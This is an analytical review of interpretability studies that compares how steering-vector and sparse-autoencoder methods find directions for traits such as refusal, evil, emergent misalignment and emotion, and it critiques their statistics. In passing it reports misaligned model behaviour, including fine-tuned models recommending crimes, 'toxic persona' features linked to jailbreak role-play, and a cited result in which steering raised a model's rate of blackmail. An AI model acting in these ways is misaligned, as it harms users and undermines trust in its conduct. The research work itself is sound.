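Even a $d$ close to zero wouldn't establish that two vectors have the same effect. The paper used 100 prompts in another test. With 100 outputs per vector, treated as separate samples, the standard error of $d$ is about $\sqrt{2/100} = 0.14$, so a measured value of 0.19 would be compatible with true values from about -0.09 to 0.47. Showing that the difference lies within 0.2 of zero would take about 136 outputs per vector, even if the measured difference were zero. Using the same prompts for both vectors could reduce that number.

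Noise in the classifiers also makes differences look smaller, because it increases the standard deviation by which they are divided. If half the variance in the scores is noise, a true difference of 0.35 appears as 0.25. For politeness, truthfulness and agreeableness, the paper used a general-purpose classifier that had not been trained on those traits.

The test with 100 prompts compared the mean difference $v$ with $v$ plus a random perpendicular vector of length 1. Over ten random vectors, the average $d$ was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. But the combined vector still contains all of $v$, and the angle between them is 45 degrees if $v$ has length 1 and smaller if $v$ is longer. The result shows that steering tolerates some added noise, a much weaker claim than perpendicular vectors being interchangeable.

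The differences weren't always small. When Venkatesh and Kurapath repeated this comparison on three sets of prompts, $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the set most like the training prompts, compared with averages between 0.09 and 0.19 for the same traits in the earlier test. They attribute the high values to greater variance in the classifiers' scores for these traits, but greater variance should lower $d$.

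### Next-word scores

The paper also measured next-token scores directly, without using the classifiers. If a perpendicular vector lay in the null space, adding it to $v$ would not change these scores. The table shows the distance between the lists of scores under different conditions. The perpendicular and random vectors have the same length as $v$.

| Model and trait | No steering against $v$ | $v$ against $v$ plus a perpendicular vector | $v$ against a random vector |
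|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 206.0 | 121.3 | 226.7 |

Adding a supposedly harmless vector to Qwen's formality vector changed the scores almost as much as steering for formality did, and for truthfulness the added vector changed them more than steering did. Across the five traits, the added vector had 85 to 105 per cent of the effect of steering in Qwen and 54 to 84 per cent in Llama.

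Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that the third column is always smaller than the fourth, by 27 to 53 per cent, but this would happen even without a null space. The vectors compared in the third column differ only by the added perpendicular vector, while those in the fourth differ by both $v$ and the random vector that replaces it. If the two resulting changes in the scores are roughly perpendicular, Pythagoras's theorem gives their combined size. For formality in Qwen this is $\sqrt{43.7^2 + 40.9^2} = 59.9$, close to the measured 57.8, and the calculation is within 15 per cent of the measured value in all ten cases. If the two changes were also equally large, the ratio of the third column to the fourth would be $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$. In Qwen the ratios are 0.67 to 0.73.

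The paper offers another reason why trait scores might stay the same. A steering vector changes the scores of related words consistently, while a random vector changes them in no particular pattern, so the random vector's effects on the trait average out. This seems reasonable, but it differs from the null-space argument because it implies that the model's outputs do change and the trait score doesn't reflect the change.

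Adding a small multiple $\alpha$ of a vector $v$ to a model's activations changes its trait score by about $\alpha\, g \cdot v$, where $g$ is the direction that raises the score fastest, so two vectors with the same $g \cdot v$ have about the same effect on the score even if they change the text in different ways. If two vectors each have a cosine of 0.3 with $g$ and are otherwise unrelated, the cosine between them is about $0.3^2 = 0.09$. This explains how nearly perpendicular vectors can both steer a trait, even if later layers respond to every dimension. Matching effects on one score are therefore weak evidence that two methods have found the same thing.

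### The null space of the activations

To estimate the size of the null space, the paper used activations instead of the Jacobian. It recorded them for 200 prompts and counted the directions along which they varied by more than a small threshold. At the middle layer there were 59 such directions out of 4,096 in Llama and 127 out of 2,048 in Qwen. The paper treats the remaining directions as having no effect on behaviour. (It reports them as 94 and 87 per cent of the total, but its own formula gives 99 and 94.)

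If each prompt contributes one activation, the activations from 200 prompts can't vary along more than 200 directions, so at least 95 per cent of Llama's dimensions would have shown no variation whatever the model had learned. More importantly, a push along a direction in which activations rarely vary could still have a strong effect on later layers. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the two null spaces are the same.

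Even if they did coincide, the null space wouldn't explain why the mean difference and the principal component have similar effects. Both vectors are weighted sums of differences between recorded activations, so they and the gap between them lie in the subspace where activations vary. Apart from any mismatch between the 200 prompts and the 50 pairs, no part of that gap lies in the space that the paper calls empty.

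### The same average, different answers

Two vectors can have the same average effect and still affect individual prompts differently. Suppose one vector shifts only half of a model's answers by 2, and another shifts only the other half by 2. Both have an average effect of 1, but they never change the same answer. The null-space argument applies only to vectors that produce the same output for every prompt, so these vectors wouldn't be equivalent.

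Mean differences from different prompt formats also have similar average effects. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the vectors from seven formats had pairwise cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Across 36 behaviours, when one vector steered a behaviour well, the others usually did too, and many of the correlations were above 0.8. On individual questions the correlations were much more mixed, and some were negative. Depending on the behaviour, steering moved the model's answers in the wrong direction on 3 to 50 per cent of questions. The formats are therefore interchangeable for someone who needs only an average shift, but their vectors affect the model differently.

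### Mentioning a hint in the chain of thought

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of building a vector for a trait closer to honesty. The trait was faithfulness in the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before an answer. The researchers gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion. They counted the reasoning as faithful if it mentioned the hint, and they tried to steer the models towards mentioning it.

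Two of their vectors were mean differences between reasoning that mentioned the hint and reasoning that didn't, one using the model's own reasoning and the other using text from templates. For the other two, an optimiser adjusted the vector to make the model more likely to write a chosen passage. One passage mentioned the specific hint, and the other was a general resolution to consider any hints in the problem.

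| Model | Cosine between the two mean differences | Cosine between a mean difference and an optimised vector | Cosine between the two optimised vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.26 | -0.03 to 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | -0.01 | -0.02 to 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.80 | -0.03 to 0.03 | 0.43 |

The optimised vectors are nearly at right angles to the mean differences in all three models, yet Nguyen and colleagues found that all four vectors had similar effects. They conclude that vectors with similar effects need not share a direction.

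The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because the clearest effects and the cosines come from different sets of questions. On MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, all four vectors raised the share of Gemma-3 12B's reasoning that mentioned the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points. The cosines come from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the vector from the model's own reasoning raised that share by only 6 points, with a margin of error of 9. In Gemma-3 4B, the effects were close to zero on every set of questions. On the questions Nguyen and colleagues used to measure the angles, the vectors may have had similar effects partly because all the effects were small.

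On MMLU, steering added a mention of the hint in 29 per cent of cases and removed one in 3 per cent. If steering had only disturbed the model's reasoning in general, it would have added and removed mentions about equally often. On GPQA, it added a mention in 22 per cent of cases and removed one in 16 per cent. Steering on MMLU also reduced the share of hint-following answers whose reasoning didn't mention the hint from 31 to 5 per cent, while the model chose the suggested answer about as often as before.

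If the angles on MMLU are as wide as on GPQA, the null space probably can't explain them. An optimiser moves a vector only along directions that change the output, since the gradient is zero along any other, so the optimised vector should contain little of the null space unless it stayed close to its starting point. Nguyen and colleagues gave every steering vector the same length. If a mean difference of that length changed every output in the same way as the optimised vector, the two would need nearly the same component outside the null space. That would leave little length for anything else, and their cosine would be close to 1. Cosines near zero suggest that the vectors affect the model differently and happen to have a similar effect on how often it mentions the hint.

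The size of the effect depended mostly on the questions. When the researchers trained a vector on one set of questions and used it on another, its effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the vector trained on the second set, and at 0.22 with its own effect on the first set. The 0.97 correlation fell to 0.75 when they measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions. Similar effect sizes may therefore reflect how easily a model changes its behaviour on certain questions more than what the vectors have in common.

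Vectors are also harder to compare when they come from different layers. Nguyen and colleagues chose a steering layer separately for each setting, and in Gemma-3 12B these ranged from layer 3 to layer 41. A vector trained on a set of reasoning puzzles at layer 3 had a cosine of only 0.04 with the MMLU vector from layer 10, but it still worked on MMLU. The layers in between may have turned the first vector into something like the second. When Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt the template vectors for four different hints at one middle layer, the average cosine between them was 0.88 in both Gemma models and 0.71 in Qwen.

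### Refusal

Different vectors could also have similar effects because the model has more than one mechanism for the same behaviour. Earlier research had suggested that a single direction determines whether a language model refuses a harmful request. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several directions that each influence refusal without much affecting one another, which they take as evidence of several distinct mechanisms. If so, two methods could find different refusal directions and both be right about the model.

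A wide angle between two directions isn't enough to show that they work through separate mechanisms, though. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that refusal directions at right angles can still influence one another, because later layers combine them in ways that a cosine at one layer doesn't capture. Evidence of separation has to come from how the directions interact inside the model.

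## Evil and general misalignment

A refusal is fairly easy to recognise, but "evil" covers anything from cruelty for its own sake to calm advice to steal. Two methods could find different directions for evil because each picked up a different part of its meaning. Even so, evil is one of the better candidates for agreement between methods, because researchers using mean differences and researchers using sparse autoencoders both report directions that make a model broadly malicious.

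### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues automated the search for such directions for character traits, including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Their pipeline uses pairs of system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation), one that elicits the trait and one that suppresses it, and the model answers the same questions under both. Asked what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, it might advise keeping the cash under one prompt and returning it under the other. A second language model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and only answers that pass both thresholds count. The persona vector is the mean difference in activations between the two sets of accepted answers at one layer, with each answer's activations averaged over its tokens.

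Chen and colleagues used these vectors to steer models, to monitor how fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) changed a model's character, and to filter training data. They also found that fine-tuning on narrow harmful data moved models along the vectors.

The same judge, using the same description of the trait, selects the answers that define the vector and later grades whether steering with the vector worked. If the judge mistakes rudeness for evil, the vector will contain rudeness and the steering test will still succeed.

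### Evil from descriptions, dialogues and stories

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted the pipeline to models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. They worked mainly with OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published copies from many points in its training. They replaced the system prompt with a description of a character, Alex, as either malicious or kind, and had the model continue a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet".

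For evil, they also built vectors from two other kinds of text: dialogues in which Alex speaks next and short stories for the model to continue. The cosine similarity between any two of the three vectors is below 0.5. They then steered the model with each vector in all three formats. The table shows the average change in the judge's evil score, with the standard deviation across answers. Without steering, the scores averaged 1.3 to 1.9.

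| Source of the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | +11.2 ± 26.5 | +21.5 ± 31.2 | +6.7 ± 22.7 |
| Dialogues | +8.8 ± 26.1 | +18.8 ± 29.3 | +3.7 ± 18.2 |
| Stories | +7.7 ± 21.8 | +25.5 ± 35.2 | +5.8 ± 19.9 |
| All three pooled | +9.0 ± 24.9 | +20.1 ± 28.7 | +8.3 ± 25.7 |

Every vector made the model more evil in every format, though the effect of the dialogue vector on stories was not statistically significant ($p = 0.064$). The standard deviations are more than twice the averages in most cells, which suggests that steering greatly changed a minority of answers and had little effect on the rest. If 15 per cent of answers rose by 74 points and the rest did not change, the average would be 11 and the standard deviation 26, as in the first cell.

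Differences between vectors are hard to establish with so much spread. The main experiments used 20 prompts with 10 answers each, so the standard error of the difference between 11.2 and 8.8 would be about 2.6 if the 200 answers per cell were independent. It would be larger because answers to the same prompt resemble one another. The test format mattered more than the vector, and all four vectors did best on dialogues and worst on stories. Similarly, the effect of vectors for mentioning a hint depended mostly on the questions.

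The ranking of the three formats also depends on the judge. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the dialogue vector had the smallest average effect. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated both the extraction and the grading with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the dialogue vector had the largest, with an average score of 21.0, compared with 15.9 for descriptions and 15.3 for stories.

### Different facets or noise

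Moskvoretskii and colleagues think that each format brings out different facets of evil. They had a language model sort the steered answers using the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, harm in response to wounded pride, harm justified by ideals, and harm for pleasure. Harm as a means to an end was the most common in every case. The description vector produced more harm in response to wounded pride, while the dialogue vector produced more harm justified by ideals and very little harm for pleasure.

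That pattern did not hold in a second model, Apertus-8B, where the dialogue vector brought out more sadism and more wounded pride. The cosines between formats were below 0.5 in Apertus too, so the formats give different directions in both models. But if the dialogue format itself evoked a particular kind of evil, the same kind should have appeared in both models. The sorting included only answers with an evil score above 50, so some of the percentages may rest on few answers.

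Sampling noise could explain part of the low cosines. The judge accepted 72 per cent of the description pairs, 28 per cent of the story pairs and only 14 per cent of the dialogue pairs. If each format started with 100 pairs, as in the main pipeline, the dialogue vector was computed from about 14.

The effect of so few texts can be estimated. Suppose a measured vector is a true vector with squared length $S$ plus random noise with squared length $N/n$, where $n$ is the number of texts. Noise from separate samples is nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space, so two measurements of the same trait have an expected cosine of about

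$$r_n = \frac{S}{S + N/n}$$

The cosine of about 0.43 that Scherbakov and colleagues found for sets of eight stories gives $N/S \approx 10.6$, which would make $r$ 0.57 for 14 texts and 0.87 for 72. Two formats with the same true direction would have a measured cosine of $\sqrt{0.57 \times 0.87} = 0.70$. The measured cosine for dialogues and descriptions is about 0.47. Noise at this level would explain some of the gap between that and 1, leaving a true cosine of roughly $0.47/0.70 = 0.67$. This estimate is rough because the noise ratio comes from other texts and another model.

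Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that switching judges hardly changed the vectors, with cosines between the two judges' versions of 0.99 for descriptions, 0.98 for stories and 0.93 for dialogues. But two judges that accept mostly the same texts will produce nearly the same average vector, even if that average is noisy. A better test would be to split the accepted texts in half and compare the vectors from each half.

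The pooled vector could in principle show whether the three formats share one effective component. If they do, averaging should cancel what is peculiar to each format and keep more of what they share, so the pooled vector should steer better at the same length. It didn't, but this is a weak test if the pool kept the texts in proportion to their pass rates, because 63 per cent of them would then be descriptions.

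There is also no discriminant check across formats. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also studied impoliteness, humour and sycophancy, but they built dialogue and story vectors only for evil because writing the extra prompts took a lot of human effort. So nobody can tell from their data whether evil in dialogues is closer to evil in descriptions than to impoliteness in dialogues. Their plots show the vectors for evil and impoliteness evolving in parallel during training, and the researchers suggest that the two may be intertwined.

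### Vectors from early in training

The same study traced each vector through OLMo's pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Usable persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. These early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining, yet they could still steer the finished, instruction-trained model.

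A cosine of 0.3 is enough to make this plausible. Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave all vectors the same length relative to the activations, so an early vector pushes the model 30 per cent as far along the final vector's direction as the final vector does. If only that part of the push mattered, vectors from later in training should have a larger effect on the finished model, and they did. Apertus is a partial exception to the claim that early vectors work. Most of its early vectors steered the finished model, but evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect.

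### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about other things. They called this emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

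Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) of 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's middle layer. They produced misaligned models by fine-tuning on bad advice in eight domains and on insecure code. Then they ran 44 prompts through the models and measured how much fine-tuning had raised each SAE feature's average activity. They steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features that had risen most, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10 per cent of answers incoherent.

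The strongest of the ten ranked tenth by activity. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it responds to jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training) that ask the model to play a role. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in its activity separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones. Its activity also rose when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

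The SAE splits "general misalignment" into several characters. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm or satire, and their directions are closer to one another than those of random features but clearly distinct. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. Models trained on obviously bad advice activated the sarcasm features, and models trained on subtly bad advice activated one for understatement.

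Fine-tuning also weakens features. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), the feature whose activity fell most is strongly active at the start of every assistant reply. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models, with under 1 per cent of answers incoherent. Many of the features that worked this way did little to misalign the original model when subtracted. A mean difference between misaligned and aligned activations would combine the features that rose with those that fell, so it would point in a different direction from the toxic persona feature even if both methods worked perfectly.

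### Persona features in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026) repeated the SAE analysis in four open models from three families. To cancel out changes due to the subject matter, they compared a model fine-tuned on subtly harmful advice with one fine-tuned on good advice from the same domain. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single feature for jailbreak personas produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning.

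About 20 per cent of the roughly 30 features they tested in each model induced misalignment. To check whether any strong push would do the same, they steered three of the models with 50 random features from the same list of features that had changed most. The random features produced misaligned answers in 0.06 to 0.20 per cent of cases on average, and the chosen ones in 2.2 to 4.6 per cent.

Vetter and colleagues, however, picked their candidate features by hand. Most of the 200 features that rose most had nothing to do with alignment, and the team gave priority to descriptions of jailbreaks, manipulation and sarcasm because earlier studies had found such features. This choice partly explains the resemblance to GPT-4o's features. The team's test of random features still shows that the chosen descriptions help predict the effects of steering.

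They also point out that three of their four effective Llama features and one of their Qwen features match ones that Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen had already reported. The two teams selected features differently but used the same SAEs for these models, so the match is no more independent than two reports of the same Gemma Scope feature.

### Mean differences from different fine-tunes

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues computed a mean-difference vector by subtracting a misaligned model's average activation on its aligned answers from its average on its misaligned ones. Adding the vector to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing the vector's direction from several other misaligned models made them better behaved. Vectors from models trained on different kinds of bad advice mostly had cosine similarities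 above 0.8 with one another.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that this convergence depends on the format of the training data. They calculated the same kind of vector for Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B after fine-tuning them on a wider set of data. Some of the data was advice rewritten as computer code, with the content unchanged. Another set contained unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which had also been shown to cause emergent misalignment.

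| Model | Vectors from models trained on | Average cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice, insecure code | -0.04 | -0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
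| Qwen | Medical advice, aesthetic preferences as code | -0.12 | -0.31 to -0.06 |

When the subject changed from medicine to music and the format stayed chat, the cosine between the two directions was 0.80. When the content stayed medical and the format changed from chat to code, the cosine was 0.46, close to the cosines between evil vectors from different kinds of text. Campbell and Fiske would have taken this pattern as a sign that the measurements reflect the method at least as much as the trait.

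Some of the drop may be noise, because changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average, and a model with few misaligned answers gives a less reliable mean. But noise pulls cosines towards zero and can't easily explain the results when Li and colleagues removed one model's direction from another. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3 per cent, whereas removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3 per cent. The insecure-code direction evidently affected the medical model, and removing it had the opposite effect to the one expected of a shared misalignment direction.

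### A subspace that exists before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning strengthens a persona that the model already has, the relevant directions should exist before fine-tuning. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for them in Qwen2.5-14B without any fine-tuning. The model wrote a reply under a neutral prompt, then processed that same reply twice, once after a prompt describing a dangerously reckless speaker and once after a prompt describing a careful one. Because the reply was identical both times, its length, vocabulary and content could not cause any difference between the activations. This removes the confound that affected the pairs of polite and rude sentences.

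From these differences, Nadaf calculated a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subject areas, one of them code. On average, 51 per cent of the squared length of a direction in one area's subspace lay in another area's subspace. The figure would be $4/5120$, or 0.08 per cent, for a random direction in the model's 5,120 dimensions, but random directions are too easy a comparison, as they were for cosines. Style subspaces built the same way overlapped across areas by 80 per cent.

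Most of the persona subspace's core, the part that all four areas share, lies outside the equivalent core for style. The two overlapped by 18 per cent, and the persona core overlapped by 10 per cent with the core for topic. This suggests that the persona subspace is not just style, but the result covers only the kinds of style that Nadaf included. Contrasts such as formal against casual writing might well leave out sarcasm or the way a villain talks.

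Nadaf also intervened on the subspace. Without intervention, fine-tuning on harmful data gave 27.7 per cent misaligned answers. Removing the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced this to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4 per cent misaligned answers. These results are strong evidence that the subspace affects behaviour, but weaker evidence that it is specific to misalignment, because removing it during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data.

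### How independent the studies are

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) compared the components that write to the residual stream across misaligned models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, calculated a mean difference for each model, and ranked the attention heads (the parallel units within an attention block) by how far each pushed the activations in that direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's, misaligned answers fell from 39 to 23 per cent in the medical model, from 51 to 13 per cent in the financial model and from 42 to 11 per cent in the sports model. Replacing the outputs of random heads had little effect.

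Swapping heads is a different type of access from reading activations, so it adds more than another vector would. But the three mean differences all rest on the same 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned replies, which the medical model generated. If the replies in those pairs differ in tone as well as in harmfulness, that difference in tone enters all three vectors. Haseeb and Tahir warn that their direction may encode the content or style of replies.

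The table sets out what the studies have in common.

| Study | Models | Way of finding the direction | Harmful fine-tuning data | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | SAE features that rise | Advice in eight domains, insecure code | GPT-4o |
| Vetter and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 27B | SAE features that rise or fall | Medical, legal and security advice | GPT-4o-mini |
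| Li and colleagues | Olmo-3.1-32B, Qwen2.5-32B | Mean difference | Advice, aesthetic preferences, insecure code | GPT-5.4 |
| Nadaf | Qwen2.5-14B | Main directions of paired differences | None to find the directions; advice and code in later tests | Qwen2.5-72B |
| Haseeb and Tahir | Qwen2.5-3B | Mean difference, then attention heads | Medical, financial and sports advice | A DeepSeek model |

The studies use different models and judges, which gives some protection against a quirk of any one of them, but their data vary less. Li, Nadaf, and Haseeb and Tahir all draw on the advice datasets that Turner and colleagues released, and language models wrote nearly all the harmful advice. Most of the studies also take their test questions from Betley's team and score answers on that team's scales for alignment and coherence. Different judges do not always agree. Li and colleagues found a correlation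 of only 0.60 between GPT-5.4's scores and human ones, and about the same between GPT-5.4 and two other language models.

The methods also agree in effect partly because of how Wang's team selected SAE features. The team chose features because they made GPT-4o misaligned, so those features were almost certain to match a mean difference in this respect. Nobody can measure the angle between GPT-4o's toxic persona feature and a mean difference from Qwen, because the two models have different activation spaces.

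Measuring that angle would require both methods in one model, but each study in the table gets its directions from only one kind of method. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, tested a relative of the sparse autoencoder on ten fine-tuned models, including misaligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models, with a separate decoder direction for each, so a unit whose direction is much longer in the fine-tuned model represents something that fine-tuning added. Their version gives extra weight to reconstructing the difference between the two models' activations. In a misaligned model, it found a unit that responds most strongly to words about seduction, manipulation, role-play and risky investments, and steering with that unit changed the model's behaviour. Kassem and colleagues report that, across the ten models,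 their method performed as well as one based on plain differences between the activations of the original and fine-tuned models, but two methods can perform equally well without finding the same direction.

The angle between a persona vector and a crosscoder unit would be hard to interpret even if it were measured. Feature splitting could make it wide, and the methods have different targets. The persona vector comes from prompts that ask for evil, while the crosscoder is used to find whatever changed in fine-tuning, which here may include an interest in investments.

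### Persona, style and format

Style could explain much of the apparent convergence. Many of the features that control misalignment in GPT-4o respond to sarcasm, satire or fiction, and answers steered with them sound like a stage villain. Vetter and colleagues tested this further by searching a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features in open models, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written texts did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. They conclude that the response structure or the model-generated phrasing matters as well as the subject.

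Style can't be the whole explanation, because the control experiments hold much of it constant. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write correct advice in the same domains as the bad advice, and fine-tuning on it did not cause misalignment. Betley's team also found no misalignment when they used nearly identical code with a different stated purpose. The difference seems to come from what the data implied about the writer's intentions, which is closer to a persona than to a style of writing.

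Li and colleagues doubt that the persona is general. In models fine-tuned on insecure code, answers were more evil the closer a prompt was to the training data, as measured in the original model's activations, with an average correlation of -0.75 between evil and distance. In models that were only instructed to be evil, the average correlation was -0.08, but individual correlations ranged from -0.66 in Olmo to 0.69 in Gemma. An evil prompt therefore does produce strong patterns in some models, though not the same pattern in each. A persona vector from evil prompts and a direction from fine-tuned models may therefore represent different things, even though a judge would call the behaviour of both models evil.

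## Emotions

Emotion vectors support a weaker claim than persona vectors because they mostly come from stories about other people, not from the model's own answers. If a model's activations on a story about a frightened sailor differ consistently from those on a story about a contented one, the model represents the concept of fear in some form. A fearful trait would be a lasting disposition of the model itself, such as a habit of writing anxious replies to any question, and feeling fear would be something further. Emotions also vary in how similar they are to one another, and most people would place disgust nearer to anger than to joy. Researchers can therefore compare how whole sets of emotion vectors are arranged in activation space, as well as whether two vectors for the same emotion match.

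### Emotion vectors in Claude

In 2026 Nicholas Sofroniew, Isaac Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic published vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used stories in which a character feels one emotion, written under an instruction never to use the emotion's name or a synonym. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, rebuilt the method from its published description. They average the activations over the stories for emotion $e$ to get $u_e$. Then they run neutral texts through the model, find the main axes $p_1, \dots, p_K$ along which those activations vary, and remove the part of $u_e$ that lies along them:

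$$v_e = u_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (u_e \cdot p_k)\, p_k$$

$K$ is the smallest number of axes that together account for half of the variance in the neutral texts. The step assumes that variation in neutral text has little to do with emotion.

Sofroniew's team found that the first principal component of the 171 vectors correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is), and the second at 0.66 with ratings of arousal (how agitated it is). The psychologist James Russell arranged human emotions along the same two axes in 1980.

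Steering with the vectors changed Claude's preferences and its rate of misbehaviour. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) cites a result in which adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent and adding the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. But steering tests a vector that the researchers already have, so it can't show that a different extraction method would find the same one.

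The Anthropic team calls these representations functional emotions and makes no claim about subjective experience. The claim that they represent emotion concepts needs a baseline, because a writer told not to use "afraid" can still use "trembling". *World Properties without World Models* (2026) supplies one with static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. Averaging these vectors over a story was enough to decode its emotion, even on new topics and when the writer had avoided the banned words. Static vectors for the emotion words alone reproduced most of the result. The test used new stories because Anthropic had not released its own, so it concerns the procedure more than Claude itself. Even so, it means that successful decoding shows little beyond what word meanings alone provide. The baseline does not address the steering results or Anthropic's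 tests with scenarios in which one quantity changes and the wording barely does.

### Who writes the stories

Van der Ben and colleagues varied the model and the stories separately. They had Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B each write nine stories per emotion for all 171 emotions, then extracted vectors from each model on both sets of stories. The table gives the highest correlation found at any layer.

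| Model | Writer of the stories | Valence, first component | Arousal, second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.43 |

Valence still appears after both changes. Arousal depends on the source of the stories and may be absent with Apertus's. The best correlation there, from 31 layers, is 0.21, which isn't clearly above noise because chance correlations across 171 emotions have a standard deviation of about 0.08.

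The valence correlation also differed between layers. In Gemma-4-E4B it was 0.83 at layer 16 and 0.14 at layer 17, although the overall arrangement of the emotions changed smoothly from layer to layer. Valence may still have been present at layer 17, but with another axis replacing it as the one with the most variance.

The team also concludes that the arrangement doesn't depend on the stories. Their evidence is that the pattern of similarity between layers looks much the same for both sets of stories. That comparison is indirect, because two different arrangements could change with depth in similar ways. A direct test would compare the arrangements from the two sets at one layer.

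Nine stories per emotion are also too few to expect the individual vectors to match well. Scherbakov and colleagues' eight-story vectors matched each other poorly, but still sorted new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. With 128 stories, the AUROC was at least 0.985 and the cosine between two such vectors was at least 0.91. A direction can therefore work as a classifier long before it stabilizes. Once it has stabilized, the way a story is presented matters little. Their five ways of putting the same story into a prompt gave vectors with average cosines of 0.92 to 0.97.

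### Stories a model writes and passages it reads

Jeong compared two ways of getting emotion vectors in small models, using 20 of the emotions Anthropic used. In one, the model wrote ten stories per emotion and he recorded the activation midway through each. In the other, the model read three prepared passages per emotion and he recorded the activation at the last token. In both cases he subtracted the average activation on neutral text. He judged each method by the average cosine between vectors for different emotions, where a lower average means better separation.

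| Model | Stories it writes | Passages it reads |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B, instruction-tuned | 0.357 | 0.665 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 0.441 | 0.596 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.493 | 0.606 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.442 | 0.601 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, base | 0.633 | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, base | 0.531 | 0.630 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.439 | 0.597 |

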